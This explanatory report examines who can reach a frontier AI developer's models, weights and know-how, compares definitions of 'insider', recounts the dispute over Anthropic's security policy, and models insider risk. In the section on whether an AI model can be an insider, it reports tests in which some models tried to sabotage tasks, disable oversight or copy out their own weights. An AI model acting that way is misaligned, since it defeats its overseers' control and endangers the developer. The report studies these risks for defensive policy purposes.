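# Who Counts as Part of an AI Developer's Workforce, and Who Has Access to Its Systems

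## The people, companies and systems involved in building an AI model

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at the leading edge of capability, usually a large language model trained with a great deal of computing power. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI, 2026) gives GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples. The company that trains such a model is its developer. Besides their own employees, developers rely on vendors, which are outside companies that supply labour, software, data, computing or testing, and they let other outsiders test their models. Many of the people involved can use or handle a model weeks or months before the public can.

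There is no public figure for how many people can reach a frontier model before its release, partly because of secrecy. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), Delaney, Maheshwari and three colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose that developers report approximate numbers of employees and contractors at each level of access, such as querying a model, fine-tuning it (training it further) or reading its internal numbers. But they want developers to send these counts to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public account of a company's defences could help a malicious insider get around them. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues accept that many security details are legitimately confidential. They also note that most outside assessments of AI companies rest on public information, which leaves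 outsiders poorly placed to work out the number themselves.

The other reason is that the question doesn't specify what kind of access it means. Someone who types questions into an unreleased model has access to it, and so, in other senses, does someone who can copy its files or who remembers how its makers trained it. A developer's workforce is everyone who does work for it, whoever employs them. An access perimeter is the set of people and automated accounts that can reach a given system or asset, with or without the developer's knowledge. The workforce and the access perimeter overlap, but neither contains the other.

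### From data collection to release

Work on a model begins with data. Developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, points out that this leaves developers with less exclusive control over the data. Data that people produce to order is more revealing. Data workers, usually working through a vendor, label, write, rank or check the data that developers use to train or test models. They need written instructions, and good instructions show what the developer wants the model to do and to refuse. The vendor's managers and engineers see the same instructions and often hold the finished data.

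Researchers and engineers employed by the developer do most of the work in pretraining, the long first run in which a model learns from the bulk of its data. They may work alongside contingent workers (freelancers, agency temps and vendors' employees), who work for the developer without being its employees. The run takes place on a cluster, a large group of linked processors in a data centre. The technicians and guards there often work for a cloud provider, and they can physically reach the machines without a login. The run produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

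Post-training turns this raw model into something fit for customers, and data workers are involved again at this stage. Some may now compare answers from the unreleased model itself, which they reach through an endpoint, a network address that accepts requests and returns the model's replies. Developers also keep helpful-only models, versions without the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Delaney and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had helpful-only snapshots during training. In a trial of virology work, Anthropic compared a group using one of these snapshots with a group using an older model and a group with no AI help. Participants in such a trial may be neither staff nor professional testers, yet they can work with an unreleased model that has no safeguards.

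Professional testers also get access to models before release. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, received access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release on 7 August. This was apparently the longest documented window among the recent models that miclchen compared in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods of evaluation. Testers often get only "black-box" access, which means they can send requests and read replies but cannot look inside the model. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a US executive order also sets up a voluntary preview of certain models for the government, ahead of any other trusted partner.

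Some outsiders get much more access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) records that Anthropic gave employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who would not appear on Anthropic's payroll because he works at Redwood Research, a separate organisation.

Before a model's release, the developer's own staff use it in their daily work. Delaney and colleagues estimate that this period lasted roughly six months for GPT-4. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* dates the end of GPT-4's pretraining to about seven months before release, which is consistent with that estimate if internal use began within about a month of pretraining ending. Later models have probably had shorter periods, though their exact length is often unknown. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February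 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April.

Internal users also include AI agents and other software, which act through non-human identities, meaning accounts or credentials that belong to a program instead of a person. Delaney and colleagues warn that internal models often have access to training infrastructure, safety tests, security controls, private code and even model weights. An employee who only has permission to talk to a model might therefore be able to use it to reach resources they have no login for.

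Releasing a model further increases the number of people, companies and systems involved, some of them before launch, because the weights must be on the servers before customers can use them. Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, inferred from sales pages listing the regions where customers can buy Claude that its weights are in a large number of Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies the same security standard in every cloud environment, but would not discuss particular partners.

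Other developers publish their weights. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI as doing so for their frontier models. Guarding any one copy is pointless after publication, but it still matters who could access the model beforehand and who can access the developer's unpublished data and methods.

### What there is to reach

The table lists the main assets involved in building a model and the groups that typically come into contact with each. Practice varies between developers.

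| Asset | Where it sits | Who typically reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very large files on servers | A limited group of engineers; data-centre staff, physically |
| Training code and clusters | Code repositories, work computers, data centres | Researchers, engineers, IT staff, some vendors' engineers |
| Endpoints of unreleased models | Internal networks, testing and labelling platforms | Many employees, some data workers, evaluators, AI agents |
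| Training data and instructions | Storage servers, vendors' platforms, shared documents | Data workers, vendors' managers, data engineers |
| User data | Product databases and logs | Support, safety and engineering staff, some vendors |
| Algorithmic insights | Code, documents, conversation, memory | Researchers, executives and many others, former staff included |

Connecting to an endpoint usually gives access to more than the model. RUSI distinguishes the model, which is the trained network, from the system, which adds an interface, data pipelines and safety filters. Many people work on the system without needing to read the weights. According to RAND, more people need to know a model's architecture (the design of the network before training) than need to read its weights. Researchers need to know the architecture to find improvements and engineers need to know it to make the model run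 faster, whereas most uses of the weights do not require anyone to read them.

### Why weights and know-how have different perimeters

Algorithmic insights are the hardest of these assets to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND report that builds on the 2024 one, defines them as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. This definition would cover a better architecture, a new way to clean training data, a post-training method, or a technique that makes a finished model cheaper to run. It excludes weights, raw datasets and methods that are already public.

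Weights are easier to confine because they are a large, discrete digital object, which RAND says is terabytes in size for frontier models. A developer can keep every copy on a small number of guarded servers and ban copies on laptops, which RAND already expects at the second of its five security levels. Staff can then work with the model through an interface that returns answers but makes the weights hard to copy. Each of these measures reduces the number of people with access to the weights while still letting staff do their jobs.

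An insight may take only a few sentences to pass on. The same training recipe can exist as code, as an internal document and in the memory of the people who devised it, and a thief needs only one of the three. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the properties that determine how exposed an insight is: its size and complexity, how many people need it for their work, the medium in which it exists, and whether outsiders can infer it by watching the model. Because of this last property, the people with access to an insight can include some who have no connection with the developer. The most valuable insights are not inherently the best protected. Experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted said that even something as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, part of the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

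The difference is clearest when an engineer leaves. The developer can cancel the engineer's login. If it forgets, it has a stale credential (a login or key that still works after its holder's need or right to use it has ended), which it can cancel later. But it can't remove what the engineer remembers. The perimeter of an insight therefore tends to grow as staff turn over, and it stops mattering only once the insight is obsolete or rivals have found it for themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogue 44 routes of attack, most of them carried over from the work on weights. They add six with insights in mind, among them former employees, elicitation (drawing information out of someone in conversation) and reading over a person's shoulder. The list also includes vendors with access to information.

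This evidence comes from a literature review and 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who contributed separately. The experts judged whether attacks were feasible, so the evidence is good support for the claim that insights can leak by more routes than weights can, but it does not show how often insights leak. A wider perimeter also does not necessarily mean a greater loss. Anyone with the computers to run stolen weights can use them immediately, but a stolen training method is useful mainly to someone who has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, or who can sell it to someone who does.

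Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing information into compartments so that fewer people know all of it. At their second level, information is shared informally on a need-to-know basis. The third level adds formal lists of authorised people, and the fourth adds a form of two-person authorisation for the most sensitive insights, meaning that two people must approve a sensitive action. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments. They think a developer could reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights. Such a company would deliberately give fewer people access to its weights than to its insights. The separation would be incomplete, because access to the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

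Experts disagree about how few people should have access even to model weights. Some of those RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people is cut drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. People may also have access without authorisation. Habryka guessed that one of Anthropic's categories of insider would include 50 to 100 people if read narrowly, and 2,000 to 3,000 if it included staff at cloud providers. An Anthropic staff member answered that people inside the company would outnumber those outside it, and doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access. Habryka replied that the relevant people were those who could get at the machines, authorised or not. Neither gave a measured count. They disagreed partly about the word "insider", which broadly means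 someone who has, or had, authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or knowledge. Its exact scope differs between standards and companies.

### Three ways to count

A count of a developer's employees covers the people on its payroll, while a count of its workforce also includes contingent workers and data workers. A count of people with access covers the human part of an access perimeter, and is meaningful only for a specified asset and date.

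An invented company with 1,000 employees is six weeks from releasing a model. It also uses 100 freelancers and agency temps, plus 2,000 data workers and 40 engineers employed by vendors. Data-centre staff and independent evaluators do not count as part of its workforce here because they serve many clients or answer to someone else, although another analyst might include them.

| Group | Employed | Working | Can query the unreleased model | Can read the weights or touch the servers |
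|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Employees | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 30 |
| Freelancers and agency temps | 0 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Data workers | 0 | 2,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Vendors' engineers | 0 | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| Data-centre staff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Outside evaluators | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Former staff with a stale credential | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,140 | 1,400 | 80 |

The company can truthfully report 1,000 employees, 3,140 workers and 1,400 people with access to the unreleased model. Eighty people have access to the model's weights. If the security team used the payroll as a list of people with access to the model, it would wrongly include 200 employees and leave out 600 people who do have access, so the error would be larger than the 400-person difference between the totals. As a list of people with access to the weights, the payroll is more than twelve times too long and still omits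 50 of the 80.

The count also depends on the period it covers. Suppose half of the 500 data workers leave during the six weeks before release and the vendor replaces them all. On any given day 1,400 people can query the model, but 1,650 people will have had access at some point by release day. The company's list of accounts may give a different total, because one person can hold several accounts, a team can share one, and AI agents have their own.

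## How security standards and company policies define an insider

Security teams use the word "insider" to decide whom to vet, train and monitor. One of the broadest definitions comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a US government agency that advises companies and public bodies on security. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* applies the term to anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources, including its people, buildings, information, equipment, networks and systems.

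### Authorised access, present or past

This definition doesn't mention employment. CISA's examples include contractors, vendors, custodians and repair staff who have a badge or device from the organisation that identifies them as having regular access. They also include anyone the organisation has given a computer, network access or sensitive information. A data worker who reads a developer's confidential labelling instructions is therefore probably an insider of that developer, even if a vendor pays the worker and runs the platform.

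A technician in a cloud provider's data centre is harder to classify. The provider issues the technician's badge and owns the servers that hold the developer's weights, so the technician is clearly an insider of the provider. Whether the technician is also an insider of the developer depends on whether rented servers count as the developer's resources, which is unclear from CISA's wording.

The words "or had" include former staff, and "knowledge" covers what they remember. Read literally, "knowledge" could cover far too many people. If "authorized" applies only to access, a rival who worked out a training method by studying a model's answers would be an insider. Most of CISA's examples suggest a narrower meaning, because they describe people whom the organisation trusts, equips or tells about its plans. But one example is just a person who knows about the organisation's pricing, costs, strengths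 and weaknesses.

CISA also has two definitions of insider threat, and they treat former staff differently. The general definition covers harm done through authorised access or an understanding of the organisation, while the one for its parent department, Homeland Security, mentions only authorised access. Only the general definition clearly covers an engineer who leaves a developer and rebuilds its training method from memory, because that engineer relies on an understanding of the organisation.

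Neither definition requires bad intent. CISA counts someone who emails a confidential file to the wrong address as an insider threat, just as it does someone who sells the file. Calling a person an insider is therefore not an accusation, and a count of insiders includes everyone in a position to do harm, most of whom will never do any.

The National Insider Threat Task Force, which sets standards for US government agencies, has a narrower definition. In January 2021 a CISA web page, *Insider Threat Mitigation*, gave the task force's wording as "any person with authorized access to an organization's resources". This covers only current authorisation, so it excludes someone who left last year but still has a working login. CISA's more recent guidance still includes people who used to have access. A legal blog post, Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary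 Insider Threat Management Teams*, describes the insiders in a January 2026 publication as people with institutional knowledge and current or prior access.

Until 2017, the definition used by the CERT insider threat centre at Carnegie Mellon University covered current and former employees, contractors and business partners who had deliberately misused their access to a network, system or data. CERT then replaced this list with any individual who has or had authorised access to an organisation's assets, and added unintentional harm. The new definition also allows for physical harm, which is why CISA refers its readers to it. It is more general, but it omits "business partner", the one phrase that might have settled whether a cloud provider's staff count as insiders.

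Under CISA's definition, the invented company in the previous section has far more insiders than employees. The definition covers the 1,000 employees, 100 freelancers and temps, 2,000 data workers, 40 vendor engineers and 25 outside evaluators, or 3,165 people. It also covers everyone who has ever left any of those groups, though the company may never have recorded how many people that is. It may also cover the 45 data-centre staff.

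### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) set out the five security levels that much of the later discussion of AI security relies on. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that a developer should be able to stop. Insiders first appear at the third level, in the same class as criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies. RAND leaves them out of the second level, even though it considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer can therefore meet the second level without promising anything about its own staff.

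RAND does not formally define an insider. It describes the aim of the third level as reducing risks from "insider threats (e.g., company employees)", which implies that there are other kinds. But nearly all the measures that follow concern employees. The developer should run background checks on all employees, screen those with access to weights or other sensitive systems every six months, and train employees to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US defence department report which found that, in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest.

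Vendors are mostly classed separately from insiders. RAND lists "vendors with access to information" as a supply-chain route of attack, while it classes bribery, extortion and the planting of job candidates as human intelligence. At RAND's third security level, any supplier whose employees, code or services could reach sensitive material must have security that matches the developer's own. This makes the vendor responsible for screening its staff, so the developer checks the company and may never learn how many of the vendor's employees have access, or who they are.

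RAND is also the source of the advice to cut the number of people with authorised access to weights, which it calls a critical part of reducing insider risk. At the third level it proposes a separate limit for each way of working with the weights:

| Kind of access | Limit |
|---|---:|
| Running any code on the weights, with a cap on how much data comes out | 100 people |
| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 people |
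| Making copies of the weights | 20 people |

RAND recommends that nobody have permanent access to the weights and that no third-party service have any access. It also recommends that developers who use a cloud provider keep the weights on machines not shared with other customers. The limits apply to authorised users, so they don't cap the number of technicians who can physically reach a server. They are also a compromise, because the 32 experts RAND interviewed, two of them specialists in insider threats, disagreed over how far to reduce access. The experts agreed much more widely that insiders are a significant source of risk.

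The 2024 report has no separate route of attack for former employees, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added only when they turned to algorithmic insights.

### Whether an AI model can be an insider

Official definitions of an insider generally refer to "a person", "an individual" or "personnel". In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out that this may leave AI models outside US agencies' insider-threat programmes. Pistillo and Stix work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The paper reduces insider risk to authorised access and actions that damage national security, intentionally or not. AI models in government now have access to classified networks, and in tests some have tried to sabotage tasks, disable oversight or copy out their own weights. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the risk from such models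 is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people.

The argument is strongest for access. A model that can read confidential files has the same opportunity to leak them as an employee who can read them, and neither of the two elements requires a human body or an employment contract. The evidence about behaviour is weaker. Most of it comes from tests designed to provoke misconduct, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests don't establish how a model will act in ordinary use. The phrase "functionally indistinguishable" also leaves out practical differences. A security team can't interview a model's former employers, and one model can act through hundreds of accounts at once.

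CISA revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* on 9 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive. That includes an outsider who fakes an executive's voice to trick an employee, but not an AI agent that misuses its own permissions. Responding to the revision in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Rex Booth, a security executive at SailPoint, argued that insiders now include machine accounts and AI agents, alongside contractors, vendors and partners. SailPoint sells software for managing such accounts, so he has a commercial reason to want a wide definition.

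The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the American definitions. Its security appendix treats a model that copies out its own weights or commits sabotage as a form of insider threat. It also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access. The phrase "might reasonably obtain" is useful because it covers an administrator who has no permission to read the weights but could grant it to himself.

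The table compares how the definitions treat four groups that a payroll leaves out.

| Definition | Contractors | Staff of vendors and cloud providers | Former staff | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Inside | Inside if the organisation gave them access; cloud staff unclear | Inside | Outside |
| National Insider Threat Task Force | Inside while authorised | Inside while authorised; cloud staff unclear | Outside | Outside |
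| CERT, 2017 | Inside | Inside if authorised; cloud staff unclear | Inside | Outside |
| RAND, 2024 | Probably inside | Mostly under supply chain | Not named | Not named |
| EU code of practice | Inside if they could reach the weights | Inside if they are contractors who could reach the weights | Not named | Inside |

### What developers' own frameworks cover

AI developers publish frameworks that set out how they will secure their models as those models become more dangerous. Anthropic's framework has produced the most detailed argument about insiders, because Anthropic divided them into classes and excluded some of them. Other developers' wording raised the question less directly.

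In 2025 Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security in terms of RAND's levels, and so adopted RAND's loose treatment of insiders. Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework allowed only a core research team to access models that the company rated high-risk, and only a small number of experts to access those it rated critical. A contractor could belong to either group. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 called for access based on job function and need, which can apply to anyone with an account. xAI aimed to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information. Read literally, this includes a disgruntled employee or vendor's engineer, but not one recruited by a foreign government.

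None of these rules depends on who pays the person. Outsiders also have little way to check whether the company has followed them, because they set no size for a "core research team" and no test for "need". Anthropic's wording was specific enough for someone to argue that the company had broken it.

### The dispute over Anthropic's policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, required certain models to meet the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, which was meant to make Anthropic "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights. The attackers in scope included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees", as quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*.

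Anthropic then divided insiders into two groups. A "basic" insider had no access to systems that process model weights. A "sophisticated" insider had standing access to such systems or could request temporary access. Only basic insiders were in scope, and Anthropic excluded any of them whom a state had compromised.

The distinction between basic and sophisticated insiders depends on access, not skill. A junior engineer who could request an hour on a server holding weights would count as sophisticated, while a marketing employee with expert hacking skills but no such access would count as basic. Anthropic's promise to stop insiders therefore covered only those with no direct way to access the weights. On this point its standard was weaker than RAND's third level, which has no exemption for insiders with access.

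A broad definition of "insider", such as CISA's, usually increases the number of people a security programme should cover. Under the exemption in version 2.2, a broad definition instead increased the number of people with access to these systems whom Anthropic had not promised to stop.

Habryka relied on this in November 2025, when he argued that a corporate espionage team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, with an executive's backing, could get physical access to the machines in its own company's data centres. Corporate espionage teams were in scope, so Anthropic had to be able to stop such a team unless an exemption applied. He considered two exemptions and rejected both. The section on cloud staff discusses whether physical access is enough to extract the weights.

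One covered about ten non-state groups that had the resources of a state and could develop new attacks using software flaws nobody else knew about. Habryka thought a team with physical access would not need such attacks. He also doubted that a list including Amazon and Google could be limited to about ten groups, because many other organisations have comparable skills.

The other exemption was for sophisticated insiders. Habryka read "insiders" as Anthropic's employees or, at most, its contractors. The list of attackers in scope supports this reading, since it refers to internal employees. The policy also separately required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even when they ran on a partner's systems, which would be odd if the partner's staff were already exempt as insiders.

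Some of his other evidence was weaker. He had consulted between five and 15 people, many with a background in cybersecurity, but they were his own contacts. He had also asked Claude and Gemini to interpret the policy, but a chatbot's reading of an ambiguous document is not independent evidence of what its drafters meant.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic staff member who appears in the thread under his first name, replied that the scenario was out of scope and that he had taken "insider" more broadly. He had looked up the term and found CISA's page, which he thought supported him. He also saw a practical reason to group together everyone with authorised access, whoever employs them, because they are all hard to defend against and a company already has an interest in keeping the group small and vetted. At that level of capability, he worried most about individual terrorists and small groups,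 and he doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners.

CISA's page gives Karnofsky only partial support. It clearly contradicts any reading limited to employees, because it includes contractors and vendors. But its examples are people the organisation itself has given a badge, a computer or information, and a cloud provider's technician may have received none of these from Anthropic. Another participant searched RAND's report for "insider" and found the same mixture as above, an "e.g." that left room for others in a text mostly about employees. Even people close to this report, the standard reference on the subject, had no settled meaning to rely on. Its acknowledgements list Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, among the experts consulted, and thank Karnofsky for help with editing, review and strategy.

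In the previous section, Habryka guessed that the narrow reading produced 50 to 100 sophisticated insiders and the broad reading 2,000 to 3,000. The broad figure, which Karnofsky disputed, is 20 to 60 times the narrow one. The next section covers how such a gap would affect an estimate of risk.

Habryka and Karnofsky also disagreed about access. Habryka pointed out that the policy referred to access to *systems that process* weights, which a data-centre manager has. Karnofsky answered that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he had asked around but was still not sure why the policy used that wording.

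This greatly reduced the exempt group, but it meant that Anthropic again had to stop everyone outside it. Karnofsky accepted that this included partner staff with physical access but no authorisation. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but said that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details. Habryka thought this protection unlikely and said that his original complaint applied again. Because he did not know whom Anthropic had authorised, he still believed that hundreds of people outside its control might be exempt, or perhaps only tens.

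At the invented company, the number of people the exemption covers depends on how "insider" is defined. Eighty people there can read the weights or touch the servers. The exemption covers 30 of them if only employees count as insiders, 35 if vendors' engineers count too, and all 80 if anyone with access to the systems counts. Under Karnofsky's later reading, it also covers 35, assuming that no data-centre worker has authorisation, and the company must be able to stop the other 45.

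Whether Anthropic broke its policy depends on facts about its cloud security that outsiders cannot check. Habryka has the better case about what the policy's words meant. The policy never defined "insider", its list of attackers used the word "employees", and its test referred to systems, not authorisation, so a reader could not have worked out Karnofsky's version from the text. But the more alarming figure of 2,000 to 3,000 depends on a reading that Karnofsky later disowned, so it should not be treated as an estimate of how many people Anthropic had authorised or exempted.

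Habryka suggested explicitly exempting the major cloud providers, using a different word for the exempt group, or at least defining the current one. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the passage. He also said the episode had made him doubt whether such specific detail belonged in the policy.

The next major version went in that direction. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the February 2026 revision, reports that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments and that Karnofsky argued for the change. He thought making specific commitments was a mistake and preferred aspirational goals. A companion piece with the same title objects that Anthropic now promises little more than to make a good argument, and decides for itself what counts as one.

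Habryka could test version 2.2 against sales pages and the policy's own footnotes because that version named classes of attacker and drew a line between them. Whatever the merits of the new approach, a goal without such lines is harder to break, and it is also harder for readers to establish which people it covers. The definitions in version 2.2 are best treated as a record of what Anthropic promised in 2025, not as its present policy.

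### Choosing a definition

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets an agenda for the field, drawing on more than 20 experts from industry, government and research. The agenda includes calls for more consistent terminology and for personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI systems, but participants rated neither among the ten most important priorities. A single definition of "insider" would in any case be unsuitable for some purposes.

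CISA's definition is the most suitable for vetting, training and closing the accounts of people who leave, because it covers contractors and former staff and does not require bad intent. Its breadth does little harm here, since giving security training to a few hundred people who turn out to have no useful access only wastes some of their time. The definition is also the right starting point for protecting algorithmic insights, because it covers people who still know them after their access has ended.

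This definition of an insider is much too broad for estimating the chance that someone steals a model's weights. Nearly all of the invented company's 3,165 current insiders have no way to reach the weights. The estimate should instead cover the weights' access perimeter, which is everyone who could get at them, including a technician who would break the rules by doing so. Theft is by definition unauthorised, so authorisation cannot be the test for who is included. It is still worth recording, because RAND's limits apply to authorised users and because a company can withdraw authorisation.

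AI models are best counted separately from people. The EU code provides that a developer must monitor and restrict them, but including them in a count of people would make the total meaningless, because one agent with 500 accounts could be counted as 500 people.

A public commitment needs the most precise wording, because outsiders will use it to judge the company. The developer should list the groups it means by "insider", such as employees, agency staff, vendors' engineers, cloud technicians and former staff, and state for each whether it promises to stop them and which assets the promise covers. If it exempts people with access, it should also give their approximate number, to a regulator if not to the public. Someone outside the company could then tell an exemption for 50 people from one for 3,000.

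## How insider risk changes with the number of people who have access

Habryka's guesses at the number of sophisticated insiders at Anthropic are useful for working out how much a wrong headcount can distort a risk estimate. This section takes them as 100 people on his narrow reading and 2,500 on his broad one.

### A simple model

Suppose that each person with access has the same small probability, p, of causing a serious incident in a given year, and that nobody's behaviour affects anybody else's. The probability that one person causes no incident is 1 − p. For N people, the probability that none of them does is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The probability of at least one incident is therefore:

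1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is, for illustration, 1 in 1,000, the probability of at least one incident in a year is about 9.5 per cent for 100 people and 92 per cent for 2,500. The larger group has 25 times as many people but only about ten times the probability, because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. The average number of incidents has no such limit, so it rises 25-fold, from 0.1 to 2.5 a year.

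Extra years have the same effect as extra people. If 100 people keep their access for ten years, they accumulate 1,000 person-years, and the chance of at least one incident reaches 63 per cent. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor who studies nuclear security, said in Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* (2017) that an insider incident may be unlikely on any given day but is likely over a long period.

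Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used the same expression to estimate how long a conspiracy could stay secret. He then treated the resulting probability as a steady rate of leaks, which makes little difference for small groups but would lower the probability for 2,500 people from 92 to 60 per cent. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) changed the method for groups that grow or shrink, to add up the risk over the whole period. A developer with many short-term workers can do the same by counting person-years, so that two people who each have access for six months together count as one person-year. But this understates the risk from people who take a job in order to steal, because any new hire could be one of them.

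### Two-person authorisation

Under two-person authorisation, what matters is the probability that the group contains at least two people who are willing to misuse their access in the same year. To get this, subtract the probability of exactly one as well:

1 − (1 − p)^N − Np(1 − p)^(N − 1)

With p still at 1 in 1,000, this gives a probability of about 0.5 per cent for 100 people and 71 per cent for 2,500. The probability is now roughly 150 times as high in the larger group, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of people. A group of 100 has 4,950 possible pairs, and a group of 2,500 has more than three million. A developer that undercounts the people with access will therefore underestimate the risk under two-person authorisation by a larger factor than the risk under single-person access.

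This also happens with smaller errors. At the hypothetical company, 80 people can read the weights or touch the servers, but only 30 of them are on the payroll. Counting only those 30 lowers the estimated chance of one bad actor from 7.7 to 3.0 per cent, a factor of 2.6, and the chance of two from 0.30 to 0.04 per cent, a factor of seven.

Two bad actors can defeat the rule only if both can approve the same action. Suppose the 2,500 people work in 50 teams of 50, and only members of the same team can approve each other's requests. The chance that any team contains two bad actors is about 6 per cent, down from 71 per cent. The two would also have to find each other, and each would risk the other reporting them.

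Insiders do sometimes conspire. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, cite a database in which about 10 per cent of the crimes were insider conspiracies. In 1998 a group of insiders at a Russian nuclear weapons plant tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

The formula also misses cases in which no insider is willing to do harm. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and forced both managers to help. A colleague who approves requests without reading them would also defeat the two-person rule.

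A group can be too small for two-person authorisation, because a second person may not be available. Bunn raised this in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), in reply to Sagan's warning in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that hiring more guards at nuclear sites could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. In the simple model, 100 people under a working two-person rule pose about the same risk as five people who can each act alone. Russia's nuclear weapons guards follow a three-person rule, which would lower the risk from 100 people to about 0.015 per cent. But Bunn noted that no public data showed how strongly the size of a guard force affects its performance.

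### Evidence about the rate

There is little good evidence to replace the assumed rate of 1 in 1,000. *Insider Threat Study*, by the U.S. Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center, says the frequency of attacks from within companies is difficult to estimate. In a talk published as CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan recalled that he and Bunn had realised the field lacked good empirical work.

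Surveys often report the share of incidents that insiders caused. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a review of the research, cites a survey in which respondents suspected insiders of 27 per cent of cybercrime incidents. The insiders' share was 29 per cent in 2004, 20 per cent in 2005 and 32 per cent in 2006, according to slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2006). In 2004, respondents could not identify the source of 30 per cent of incidents. The insiders' share can rise just because outsiders attacked less often, and it can't be converted into a rate per person without knowing how many people had access.

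Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) draws on other surveys that asked what percentage of organisations had experienced an insider incident. This percentage is closer to the chance of at least one incident in a group, but estimating p from it would still require the size of each organisation's access perimeter.

*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examined 83 people who took material from the US defence department without permission. All were arrested after November 1985 and had been convicted or pleaded guilty by the end of 2017, which is about 2.6 people a year. If a million people had access at any one time, a number assumed only to give a sense of scale, the rate would be 2.6 in a million a year, hundreds of times lower than 1 in 1,000.

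The true rate must be higher than the rate of public convictions, though nobody knows by how much. Jaros and colleagues describe Harold Martin, a contractor who was arrested in 2016 and accused of taking 50 terabytes of data over two decades. He did not meet their study's criteria because he was still only accused when it appeared. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), which also used public sources, identified 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. Contractors and people without security clearances made up larger shares of the 67 who began in 1990 or later than of those who began earlier. The number of cleared government employees would therefore be an increasingly poor denominator for these cases.

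Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: PRISM, an internet surveillance programme at the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unreliable forensic tests. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least half by the time each secret came out. This gave a p of about 4 in a million per person per year for PRISM and Tuskegee, and 2.45 in 10,000 for the FBI case.

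| Annual probability per person | At least one incident, 100 people | At least one incident, 2,500 people |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 (illustrative) | 9.5% | 92% |
| 2.45 in 10,000 (Grimes, FBI) | 2.4% | 46% |
| 4.1 in a million (Grimes, NSA) | 0.04% | 1.0% |

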